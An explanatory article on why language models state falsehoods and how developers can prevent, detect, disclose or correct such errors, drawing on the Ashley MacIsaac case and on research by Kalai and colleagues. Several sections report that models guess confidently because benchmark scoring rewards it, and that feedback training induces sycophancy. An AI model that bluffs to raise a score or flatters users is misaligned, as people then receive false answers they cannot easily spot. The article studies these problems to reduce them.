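# Preventing factual errors in AI systems, or detecting and correcting them

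## Factual errors in language models and four ways to deal with them

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and write the summaries that Google places above its search results. They sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers and researchers disagree about whether developers can prevent hallucinations or must find and correct them as they occur.

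In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a planned concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read a Google AI summary that falsely said he had been convicted of internet luring and sexual assault. *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (The Globe and Mail, 2025) reported that the summary had blended his biography with that of another man, apparently a resident of Newfoundland and Labrador with the same surname. The First Nation apologised and told MacIsaac he was welcome to play there in future. Google changed its results, and a search for his name alone stopped producing an AI biography. A search that combined his name with a town connected to the other man still produced a summary that mentioned a conviction for sexual assault, but that summary later disappeared too.

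The case involves three things that are easy to confuse. The first is the source of the error, which is whatever in the model, its training or its documents causes it to produce a given falsehood. MacIsaac told The Canadian Press that the material came from online articles about the other man (*AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, 2025), so the fault probably lay in the step that attached those articles to his name. The second is the false statement that appeared on the screen. The third is the harm, which includes a lost concert, fear for his safety, and bookings he may have lost without knowing it.

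A false statement, its source and the harm it causes can each outlast the others. The second search suggests that Google had at first removed one false statement while its source kept working. The harm continued after the summaries disappeared, and MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, he claimed that the company had offered neither an apology nor a full retraction, although he had earlier told The Canadian Press that Google had apologised. He dropped the suit that July, 105.9 The Region (2026) reported, so it produced no judgment on who is legally responsible for such a statement.

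### How a model comes to write a falsehood

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, the model processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next word better. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern. This works very well for spelling and brackets, because the same patterns recur in millions of places, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. Even if the date appears in only one obituary, or nowhere, the model has learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it can complete "was born on" with a plausible but wrong date. OpenAI compares the task to learning pets' birthdays from their photographs, where no number of labelled pictures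 would help. When its staff asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work, they got three different dates, all wrong.

Flawed training data add to a model's errors. Web pages contain mistakes, and the data stop at some date, so they miss later changes. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that models that have had only pretraining would make errors even if their training text were perfect. The paper also points to errors caused by how models process text. They handle it as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, so they are poorly suited to counting the letters in a word, however often that word appeared in training.

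In the second stage, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and gives helpful replies by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output. This removes many falsehoods but can also add some. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

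In November 2025 the same researchers asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context. The wording gives readers little help in spotting such errors, because a model generates true and false sentences by the same process.

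A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, though some definitions are broader. Kalai and colleagues use the word only for falsehoods stated with confidence, while *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, uses it for any false information a model outputs. If a model answers "possibly 10 September, but I am not sure" and the date is wrong, only the broad definition counts the answer as a hallucination. Under the narrow definition, a developer who trained a model to hedge could report fewer hallucinations even if the model gave just as many wrong dates.

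### Errors against the world and errors against a document

Whether a statement is an error also depends on what one holds it up against. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, give the example of a model that names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal. His mother was Dulce of Barcelona, and to spot the mistake a reader has to know some Portuguese history or look it up. In another of their examples a user asks for a summary of a short text about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the model writes about a friend called Lucas. Anyone with the text in hand can see what went wrong. (They add a further class, in which a model contradicts its own earlier sentences.)

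Much of the literature uses "factuality" to mean agreement with the world and "faithfulness" to mean agreement with a supplied text. An answer can fail at both. In an example from *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026), the document gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 ft), and the model answers 1,083 metres. An answer can also be faithful but not factual, as when a summary repeats an article's mistake, or factual but not faithful, as when a model departs from an outdated document and happens to state the current fact.

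The distinction matters for grounding, which means making a model answer from supplied or retrieved documents instead of from memory. Part of the problem then becomes comparing two texts, which a person or a program can do without knowing much about the subject. The comparison doesn't establish whether the documents are true or, as in MacIsaac's case, whether they are about the right man.

Neither test works on statements that no available source confirms or refutes. Zhang and colleagues count all such statements as hallucinations to keep the standard clear, but acknowledge that others would not. Brunello concludes that the field still lacks a measurable definition. Two careful graders can therefore mark the same answer differently.

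### Prevention, detection, disclosure and correction

Four strategies address such errors, and they are easiest to tell apart by when they act. Prevention acts before the system makes a false statement. It includes better training data, scoring rules that stop rewarding guesses, and documents that supply missing facts. In MacIsaac's case, prevention would have meant a system that established which man an article described before writing about either.

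Detection looks for errors in text the model has already generated, whether or not anyone has read it. A second program might compare the draft summary with the articles behind it and find that the convicted man lived in a different province. Detection helps the reader only if the system then withholds the sentence, adds a warning to it or sends it to a person for review.

Disclosure helps readers judge how far to trust a statement as they read it, through a stated degree of confidence, a citation or a general disclaimer. Readers then decide what to do with that information. The leaders of the First Nation might have opened a linked article and seen that it concerned somebody else, or they might not have clicked the link.

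Correction comes after someone has established that a statement is false. It can mean repairing the statement, its effects or its source, and a company that says it has "corrected" an error may have done only one of these. Google repaired the statement by taking the summary down. The First Nation's letter of apology partly repaired the effects. Repairing the source would mean changing whatever led the system to treat the two men as one. Google did not describe any such change, and its spokesperson told The Globe and Mail only that the company uses such cases to improve its systems.

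Management is the use of detection, disclosure and correction together, on the assumption that some errors will occur whatever developers do. In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) draw similar distinctions. They class a method as prevention if it changes the data or training, as detection if it finds a hallucination after the model has produced it, and as mitigation if it improves or trims existing output. They sensibly allow overlap, since some methods fit more than one class.

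Kalai and colleagues tested a system that has a model answer the same question twice, independently, and then asks the model whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the system declines to answer. When the check catches a false answer, this can be called prevention, because the user never sees the error, or detection, because the model made the error before the check caught it. The choice depends on where one draws the boundary of "the system". A model that replied "I don't know" straight away, without drafting an answer, would be a case of prevention on either view.

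On a test of 4,326 short factual questions, the double check cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% of all questions to about 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, going by the scores that Kalai and colleagues report. The check works best on errors that vary from one attempt to the next, like the three birthdays. An error that recurs gets through, so a system that twice read the same articles about the wrong MacIsaac could well have merged the two men both times.

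Declining to answer, or abstention, prevents a false statement but doesn't supply the missing information. Someone who needs to know what PGGB stands for learns nothing from "I don't know", though that is safer than a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues count evasive replies as a separate defect, which they call under-informativeness. Still, recognising a gap in knowledge can be much easier than filling it. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

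### What a "hallucination rate" measures

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly or leave it unanswered, so one number cannot describe its performance. If a model gets 60 of 100 test questions right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered, its accuracy is 60%, its error rate is 10% and its abstention rate is 30%. The three rates always add up to 100%, so a model can lower its error rate either by getting more questions right or by answering fewer.

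Published "hallucination rates" divide the 10 wrong answers by different totals.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| questions the model attempted | 10 ÷ 70 | 14% |
| questions it did not answer correctly | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |

Kalai and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by all questions, which shows how often someone asking such questions will get a false answer. Dividing by attempted questions gives the chance that a given answer is wrong, which is more useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, divides by the questions the model did not get right, including any it answered only in part. Its figure shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

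That last rate can mislead anyone who reads it as how often a model makes errors. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 99 right has a hallucination rate of 1% by either of the other methods but 100% by this one, because its only failure was a wrong answer rather than an abstention. The choice of denominator also affects how large an improvement looks. In OpenAI's comparison of two of its 2025 models on the same kind of short factual question, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate, with 22% right, but got 26% wrong. The newer model's hallucination rate was lower by 49 percentage points as a share of all questions, about 22 points as a share of attempted questions, and about 65 points as a share of questions not answered correctly.

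### The dispute

OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, and Kalai and colleagues trace them to training objectives and scoring rules, which developers can change. Others hold that some falsehoods will always get through. Brunello describes hallucination as a fundamental limitation of present models, and if that is right, much of the effort has to go into finding errors, warning readers and repairing the damage. Critics of this approach object that it can leave the error in place, as seems to have happened when Google removed one summary about MacIsaac and a slightly different search brought the accusation back. The two sides partly agree, since OpenAI also says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find. They disagree about whether a model can recognise the gaps in its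 knowledge reliably enough to abstain, and about how many correct answers users would give up for a model that does so.

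## The argument that errors cannot be fully prevented

Several mathematical proofs support the view that some falsehoods cannot be prevented. One group concerns the limits of what any computer program can calculate, another the statistics of learning from text, and a third the difficulty of learning all true statements from examples alone. The proofs use different definitions of hallucination and different assumptions about the model, so some imply more about chatbots than others.

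### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function they call the ground truth. A language model is also a function, which takes in text and returns text. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its answer to at least one question differs from the ground truth. This definition does not depend on how the model works inside, so their proof that hallucination is inevitable applies to any architecture and any amount of training data.

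The proof uses diagonalisation, the method with which Georg Cantor showed in the 19th century that some infinite sets are larger than others. It applies to any class of models that a program could list one by one. Imagined as a table, each model has a row containing its answers, and each possible question has a column. (A model that has seen more training examples counts as a new model with its own row.) The proof then defines the correct answers by going down the diagonal, so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on.

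| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. A second version of the proof makes the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of models 1 through n. This is always possible when an answer can be any string of text. Model 3, for example, is then wrong about question 3 and every later question, so each model fails on infinitely many questions.

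All current language models fall within such a class, because their running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length, and a program can list all functions of that kind. No program can list every possible model, however. For models in general, Xu and colleagues therefore prove only that each model has some ground truth on which it makes errors. A program can compute that ground truth, so a different model would answer every question about it correctly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result, that there is a single ground truth on which every possible model errs on infinitely many questions. No program can compute this ground truth, because that program would itself be a model that makes no errors.

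The argument is weakest where it applies a result about an imaginary world to the real one. Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that their imaginary world is part of the real one. But in their proof they choose the truth so that it contradicts the models, whereas the mother of Afonso II was Dulce of Barcelona regardless of what any model answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the argument as a proof that hallucination is inevitable, acknowledges that it assumes a truth from outside the set of models.

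The result matters in practice only if people ask for things that the model cannot compute. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. There are more than a million such strings at 20 characters, and each further character doubles the number, so every present model fails at some length. Answering a question about a fiddler's criminal record is not a task of this kind.

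Xu and colleagues also note two exceptions. A model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and their general theorem does not apply to a system that can consult a database, search engine or calculator. The proof starts with a fixed model and then chooses a truth that contradicts its answers, which doesn't work if the model can look up the truth. They leave open how well such systems would scale to real tasks.

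### Infinitely many errors that users almost never meet

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the theorem as a reason to change the goal from eliminating hallucinations to reducing and managing them. Suzuki and colleagues reply that the theorem cannot explain the errors people encounter, because it ignores how often people ask each question. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the 20th is wrong about infinitely many questions, but a user would encounter an error only about once in a million questions.

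They also prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of an error as small as desired, whatever the ground truth is. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores the answer to every question in its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. Questions beyond a certain length are rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so with enough data the program has seen nearly every question that anyone will ask.

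Nobody could build a chatbot this way, and Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest it. The training answers must be correct, the training questions must resemble those that users ask, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. Patterns in real language should reduce the amount of data needed, but they are hard to turn into assumptions that would support a proof.

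The reply still works against the diagonal argument. The theorem is compatible with an error rate of one in a million or one in a trillion, so if a model often errs on ordinary questions, the cause must lie in its data or training method. Whether an error rate that low is acceptable depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues point out that data compression relies on the same reasoning, since Shannon's source coding theorem allows a code to leave out a vast number of possible messages whose combined probability is tiny.

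### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

OpenAI's researchers countered the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by describing a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums, such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. As long as the database is correct, the system never hallucinates.

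The diagonal argument does not rule out such a system. Xu and colleagues write that a model which answers any unseen question "will hallucinate in some formal world". That is true of the calculator too, because one can imagine a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11, but it is no reason to distrust the calculator in the actual world. The example shows that zero error is possible, though a system that declines nearly every request would make a poor chatbot. It does not show how much a system can answer without making errors.

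### Arguments from undecidable problems

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, argue more broadly that every stage of a language model's work, from compiling the training data to retrieving facts and generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination, and that no change to the architecture, the data or the fact-checking can remove it. They draw on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. Gödel's theorem states that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The halting problem is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. Suzuki and colleagues describe the argument as a reduction to the halting problem and essentially another use of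 diagonalisation.

Both results are sound, but they do not support such a broad conclusion. A program that must answer yes or no to every halting question will get some wrong, but one that is allowed to decline can answer just the easy ones and get them right. Unprovable statements do not force a model into error either. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. A model that says the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove it is correct.

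A non-zero probability of error is also a very weak finding. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, any model that gives every string some positive probability will sometimes produce a falsehood, but falsehoods will be rare if that probability is small. Banerjee and colleagues' examples of factual errors involve nothing undecidable. In one, a model reports a patient's blood sugar as 150 mg/dL when the correct value is 120, and a simple program could compare the two numbers.

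### From writing statements to judging them

The arguments so far establish that errors exist, but not how many. Kalai and Vempala derived a minimum error rate for models that have had only pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can abstain. The extension compares writing true statements with recognising them.

Consider a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution (the source from which the training text is a sample) and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to label each statement as valid or not. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

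err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that a statement the model generates is false |
| err_iiv | The model's error rate on the "is it valid?" test |
| V and E | The set of valid statements and the set of plausible falsehoods (vertical bars around a letter mean the number of statements in the set) |
| δ | The gap between how often the model's own statements and how often those from the training distribution have a probability above the threshold |

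The proof treats two kinds of test mistake separately. If the model accepts a falsehood, it has given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. The falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other mistake is to reject true statements. This happens when the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together they then get at most |V|/|E|, which is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber truths. But a model that imitates its training text well puts the same total probability below this 1/|E| threshold as the training distribution does, to within δ. Little of that probability can go to true statements, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

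The term δ measures calibration in a weak sense, which requires only that the share of the model's statements above the threshold be about the same as the share in the training distribution. Calibration usually means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the two shares differed, training could still easily improve the model's predictions by multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by a common factor.

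The bound applies to errors with different causes. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word. It cannot distinguish the prompt that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind", so if both prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half of the time. A model that uses the whole sentence avoids this error, but no improvement to the model can supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

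### The birthday example

Suppose the training data contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, and in 20% of them the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It matters because it estimates how many birthdays are missing from the data. The model may still get the singleton birthdays right, because it can memorise a date it has seen once.

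The estimate goes back to Turing. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the next catch has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. This is because 20 of the 100 would have been new species if caught after the other 99. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only ones for that person, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

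The training data holds no clue to those people's birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues, in their proof, treat the correct dates as if they were drawn at random after training. In the "is it valid?" test, the model then cannot distinguish the true date from a false one, and it labels half of these statements wrongly on average. Statements about unseen birthdays make up about 20% of the test, so err_iiv is at least about 10%, and doubling it gives an error rate of about 20%.

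The full theorem, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate. The first is about half a percentage point, because there are two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know") for every 364 wrong dates. The second accounts for chance variation in the data and equals (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. For a billion examples, it is also about half a point. The third, δ, measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. With a singleton rate of 20%, such a model therefore gets at least about 19% of the birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20%, so the true minimum cannot be much higher than 19%.

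The result depends heavily on the type of fact. Country capitals appear many times in any large text collection, so their singleton rate is close to zero, the bound gives no information, and models rarely get them wrong. Trivial one-off details, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where and why, are at the other extreme. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of the posts about such details might appear only once, so a calibrated model would invent about half of what it wrote on the subject.

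Titles of books and articles do not fit the pattern well, because models have been notorious for inventing them even though they usually appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause these errors or errors in arithmetic, and conclude that different architectures and learning methods might reduce both.

### Giving up calibration

Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, despite their paper's title, because it applies only to calibrated models. A model that gave the birthdays it had memorised and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. It would abstain on 20% of questions, whereas the training text always gave a date, so δ would be 0.2 and the minimum error rate would fall to zero. Training after pretraining can make a model behave more like this, although scoring that rewards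 guessing has the opposite effect.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent errors. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, and a larger training set alone does not change this. To avoid error, a model would have to stop both imitating the training text and producing new statements.

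The proof assumes that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for facts that follow from rules. For example, a calculator can work out that 572 < 120,523 even if it has never processed that statement before. The theorem therefore applies to unseen statements that a model can only guess, not to those it can derive.

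### Avoiding falsehoods or covering every truth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied what a model gives up when it avoids falsehoods. Their work belongs to a line of research that treats the set of valid statements as an unknown language. A learner sees only valid examples, one after another, and gets no feedback on its own mistakes. Classical results show that such a learner often cannot identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, given a list of candidate languages, the learner can still reach a point after which every new statement it produces is valid.

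That success can reduce breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid statements. OpenAI's researchers summarise the finding as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data either produces invalid statements or leaves out some valid ones.

Suppose the valid statements are either all the whole numbers, including the negative ones, or only those above some floor, and the learner isn't told which, or where the floor would be. It is given valid examples such as 4, −7 and 12. A learner that always names a number higher than any it has seen is never wrong, but it leaves out nearly all the negative numbers. To cover them, it has to name numbers below the lowest one it has seen. If there is a floor, it will eventually name an invalid number, and no quantity of valid examples can prove that there is no floor.

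The argument depends on the learner getting no feedback. A single report that −50 is invalid would show the learner that a floor exists. OpenAI's researchers cite a 2018 method by Hanneke and colleagues that minimises hallucinations by having the learner ask a judge, such as a person, whether its statements are valid. The method needs a reasonable amount of data but too much computation to be efficient. Breadth matters less to someone who needs one correct treatment for a headache than to someone who needs a list of every known side effect of a drug.

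Even a learner that is allowed some errors cannot always succeed. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines learners that may keep making errors forever, as long as their error rate stays below a set limit. For some collections of languages that are too large to list, no learner can guarantee any rate below 100%. These collections, like the ground truth of Xu and colleagues, are mathematical constructions, so the theorem does not predict a chatbot's error rate.

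### What a system can answer without ever being wrong

A system that can abstain could avoid all errors by never answering, so the question becomes how much it can answer without erring. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, gives a precise limit for formal mathematics. A standard set of axioms for arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. No program that always replies with yes, no or an abstention can say yes to every statement the axioms prove and no to every statement they refute, even if it may abstain on all the open ones. Such a program, if it is never wrong, must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms prove or refute.

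The limit does not hold in every field. Imamura notes that in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can in principle correctly determine whether any statement is true or false. But the time it needs grows so fast that Xu and colleagues include the problem among those that present models cannot fully solve.

The theorems rule out answering every question without error, but not a low error rate, which a model can sometimes reach while giving up very few correct answers. In the birthday example, a model that guesses whenever it has not seen a date gets 80.05% of the questions right and 19.95% wrong. A model that abstains in those cases gets 80% right and none wrong. Abstaining loses only 0.05 percentage points in correct answers because a guess among 365 dates is rarely right.

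The second model has to recognise which birthdays it has seen, and no theorem here determines how well a real model can do that. The double check that Kalai and colleagues tried on Gemini 3 Pro lost far more correct answers and still let some errors through. Experiments would have to show how much closer a developer can get to the ideal.

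## The case for prevention

People who favour prevention argue that most factual errors are guesses. A model that invents a birthday is guessing, they say, as a student does in an exam, because its developers trained and selected it on scores that reward guessing. If developers changed the scores and the training based on them, most of the errors should disappear. Kalai and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in their paper in *Nature*.

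### Why guessing pays

If a test gives no points for "I don't know", even a wild guess at a birthday scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues looked for this kind of scoring in ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, from four influential leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. In WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some faults, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" can therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts. SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, scores a reply that admits uncertainty the same as a wrong repair.

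Leaderboards influence models indirectly, because developers choose their data, model designs and training methods largely by what raises scores. A technique that removes many wrong answers but also loses a few right ones appears to make the model worse, so developers may never adopt it. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more tests devoted to hallucination will help much, because a cautious model would do well on those but still score worse on all the others.

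Their best evidence that errors are guesses comes from a small comparison near the end of the paper. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, on which they also tried the double check. Each model answered the questions first as written, then with a note that only right answers earned credit, so it should make its best guess if unsure.

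| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The first two rows differ only in the instruction given to GPT-5-mini. Encouraging it to guess produced about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The older model, o4-mini, guessed almost every time without encouragement. Its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini without the encouragement, but GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both models guessed, so the original ranking reflected their willingness to guess.

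OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower headline score. Such scores evidently discourage developers from releasing cautious models but don't prevent it, so the incentive to score well only partly explains why errors persist.

### Stating the price of a mistake

Teachers have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers, but it is hard to decide how many to take off. An invented meaning for an acronym does little damage, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks right answers first, no answer second and wrong answers last, without quantifying the differences.

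Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is better than declining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If t is this threshold, then L = t/(1 − t), so an examiner who wants answers only above 75% confidence has to deduct 3 points for a wrong answer.

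If a model is 60% sure of a date and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. With a penalty of 1, the expected score rises to 0.2, so it should answer.

| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Value of answering at 60% confidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
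| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.75, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers, so it again does better to decline. Kalai and colleagues used this wording in their main experiment because it is easier to follow, and a smaller trial with penalties suggested similar performance.

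An unstated penalty for errors also makes cautious models score higher, but it can reward only one fixed level of caution. Stating the penalty lets a developer check whether the same model guesses when errors carry no penalty and holds back when the penalty is high. Such a model need not score lower on tests of plain accuracy, because it would be told to guess on those tests.

Some benchmarks already record models' stated confidence, but Kalai and colleagues explain why this is no substitute for preventing errors. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions, reports a calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from its actual accuracy. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated, but it would still have given the user 2,500 false answers, and some users ignore warnings of low confidence.

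### The experiment with four models

In February 2026 the researchers tested whether open rubrics would make a developer more willing to adopt the double check, an error-reducing technique in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. They ran it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The first two columns below are for plain questions. The last shows the average score per question for questions with a stated threshold of 50%, equivalent to a penalty of 1.

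| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with the threshold stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the double check for all four models, because each gets fewer questions right. With errors priced in, the same technique improves every model. (The four shouldn't be ranked against each other on these figures, because the researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs.)

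Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself and would happen even if the model were not told about it. With a hidden penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score still rises from 0.43 to 0.52 when the double check is added. Stating the penalty in a sentence or two of the prompt also prevented many errors, because models adjusted their behaviour before any check was applied. Without the double check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 under the hidden penalty and 0.18 under the stated one, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22.

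Kalai and colleagues also report that the technique helps under an open rubric with no penalty for errors, where Gemini's accuracy rises from 0.71 to 0.73. That result is weaker than it sounds because they changed the technique's second step. Declining to answer has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The gain suggests that a second attempt improves a guess, not that models can now abstain without losing right answers.

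At the higher penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the double check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. In all cases but one, the models declined more often as the required confidence rose, but not often enough. They overestimated their chances of being right even though they were told the penalty for an error. A scoring rule applied only at test time does not fix this, although training models under such a rule might.

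The double check also gives a rough idea of how many errors are guesses. In three of the models, it removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, which varied between attempts as guesses would. In Claude Opus 4.5, it removed only a third. Some of the remaining errors may be guesses that happened to agree, but others probably come from something stable in the model, such as a mistake it learned because it was repeated across the web. Changing the incentives would do much less to prevent these stable errors, because a model that is confidently wrong will answer under almost any penalty.

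Open rubrics also have a practical weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, in that few users tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. For ordinary use, the developer must still choose a default level of caution or train the model to work out from the question how much harm an error would do. Grading answers only as right, wrong or declined is also crude, since it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912".

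### A ranking that counts errors

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that ordinary benchmarks reinforce overconfidence in the later stages of training. Artificial Analysis therefore built a test that penalises wrong guesses. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and leaves the total unchanged when the model declines to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0.

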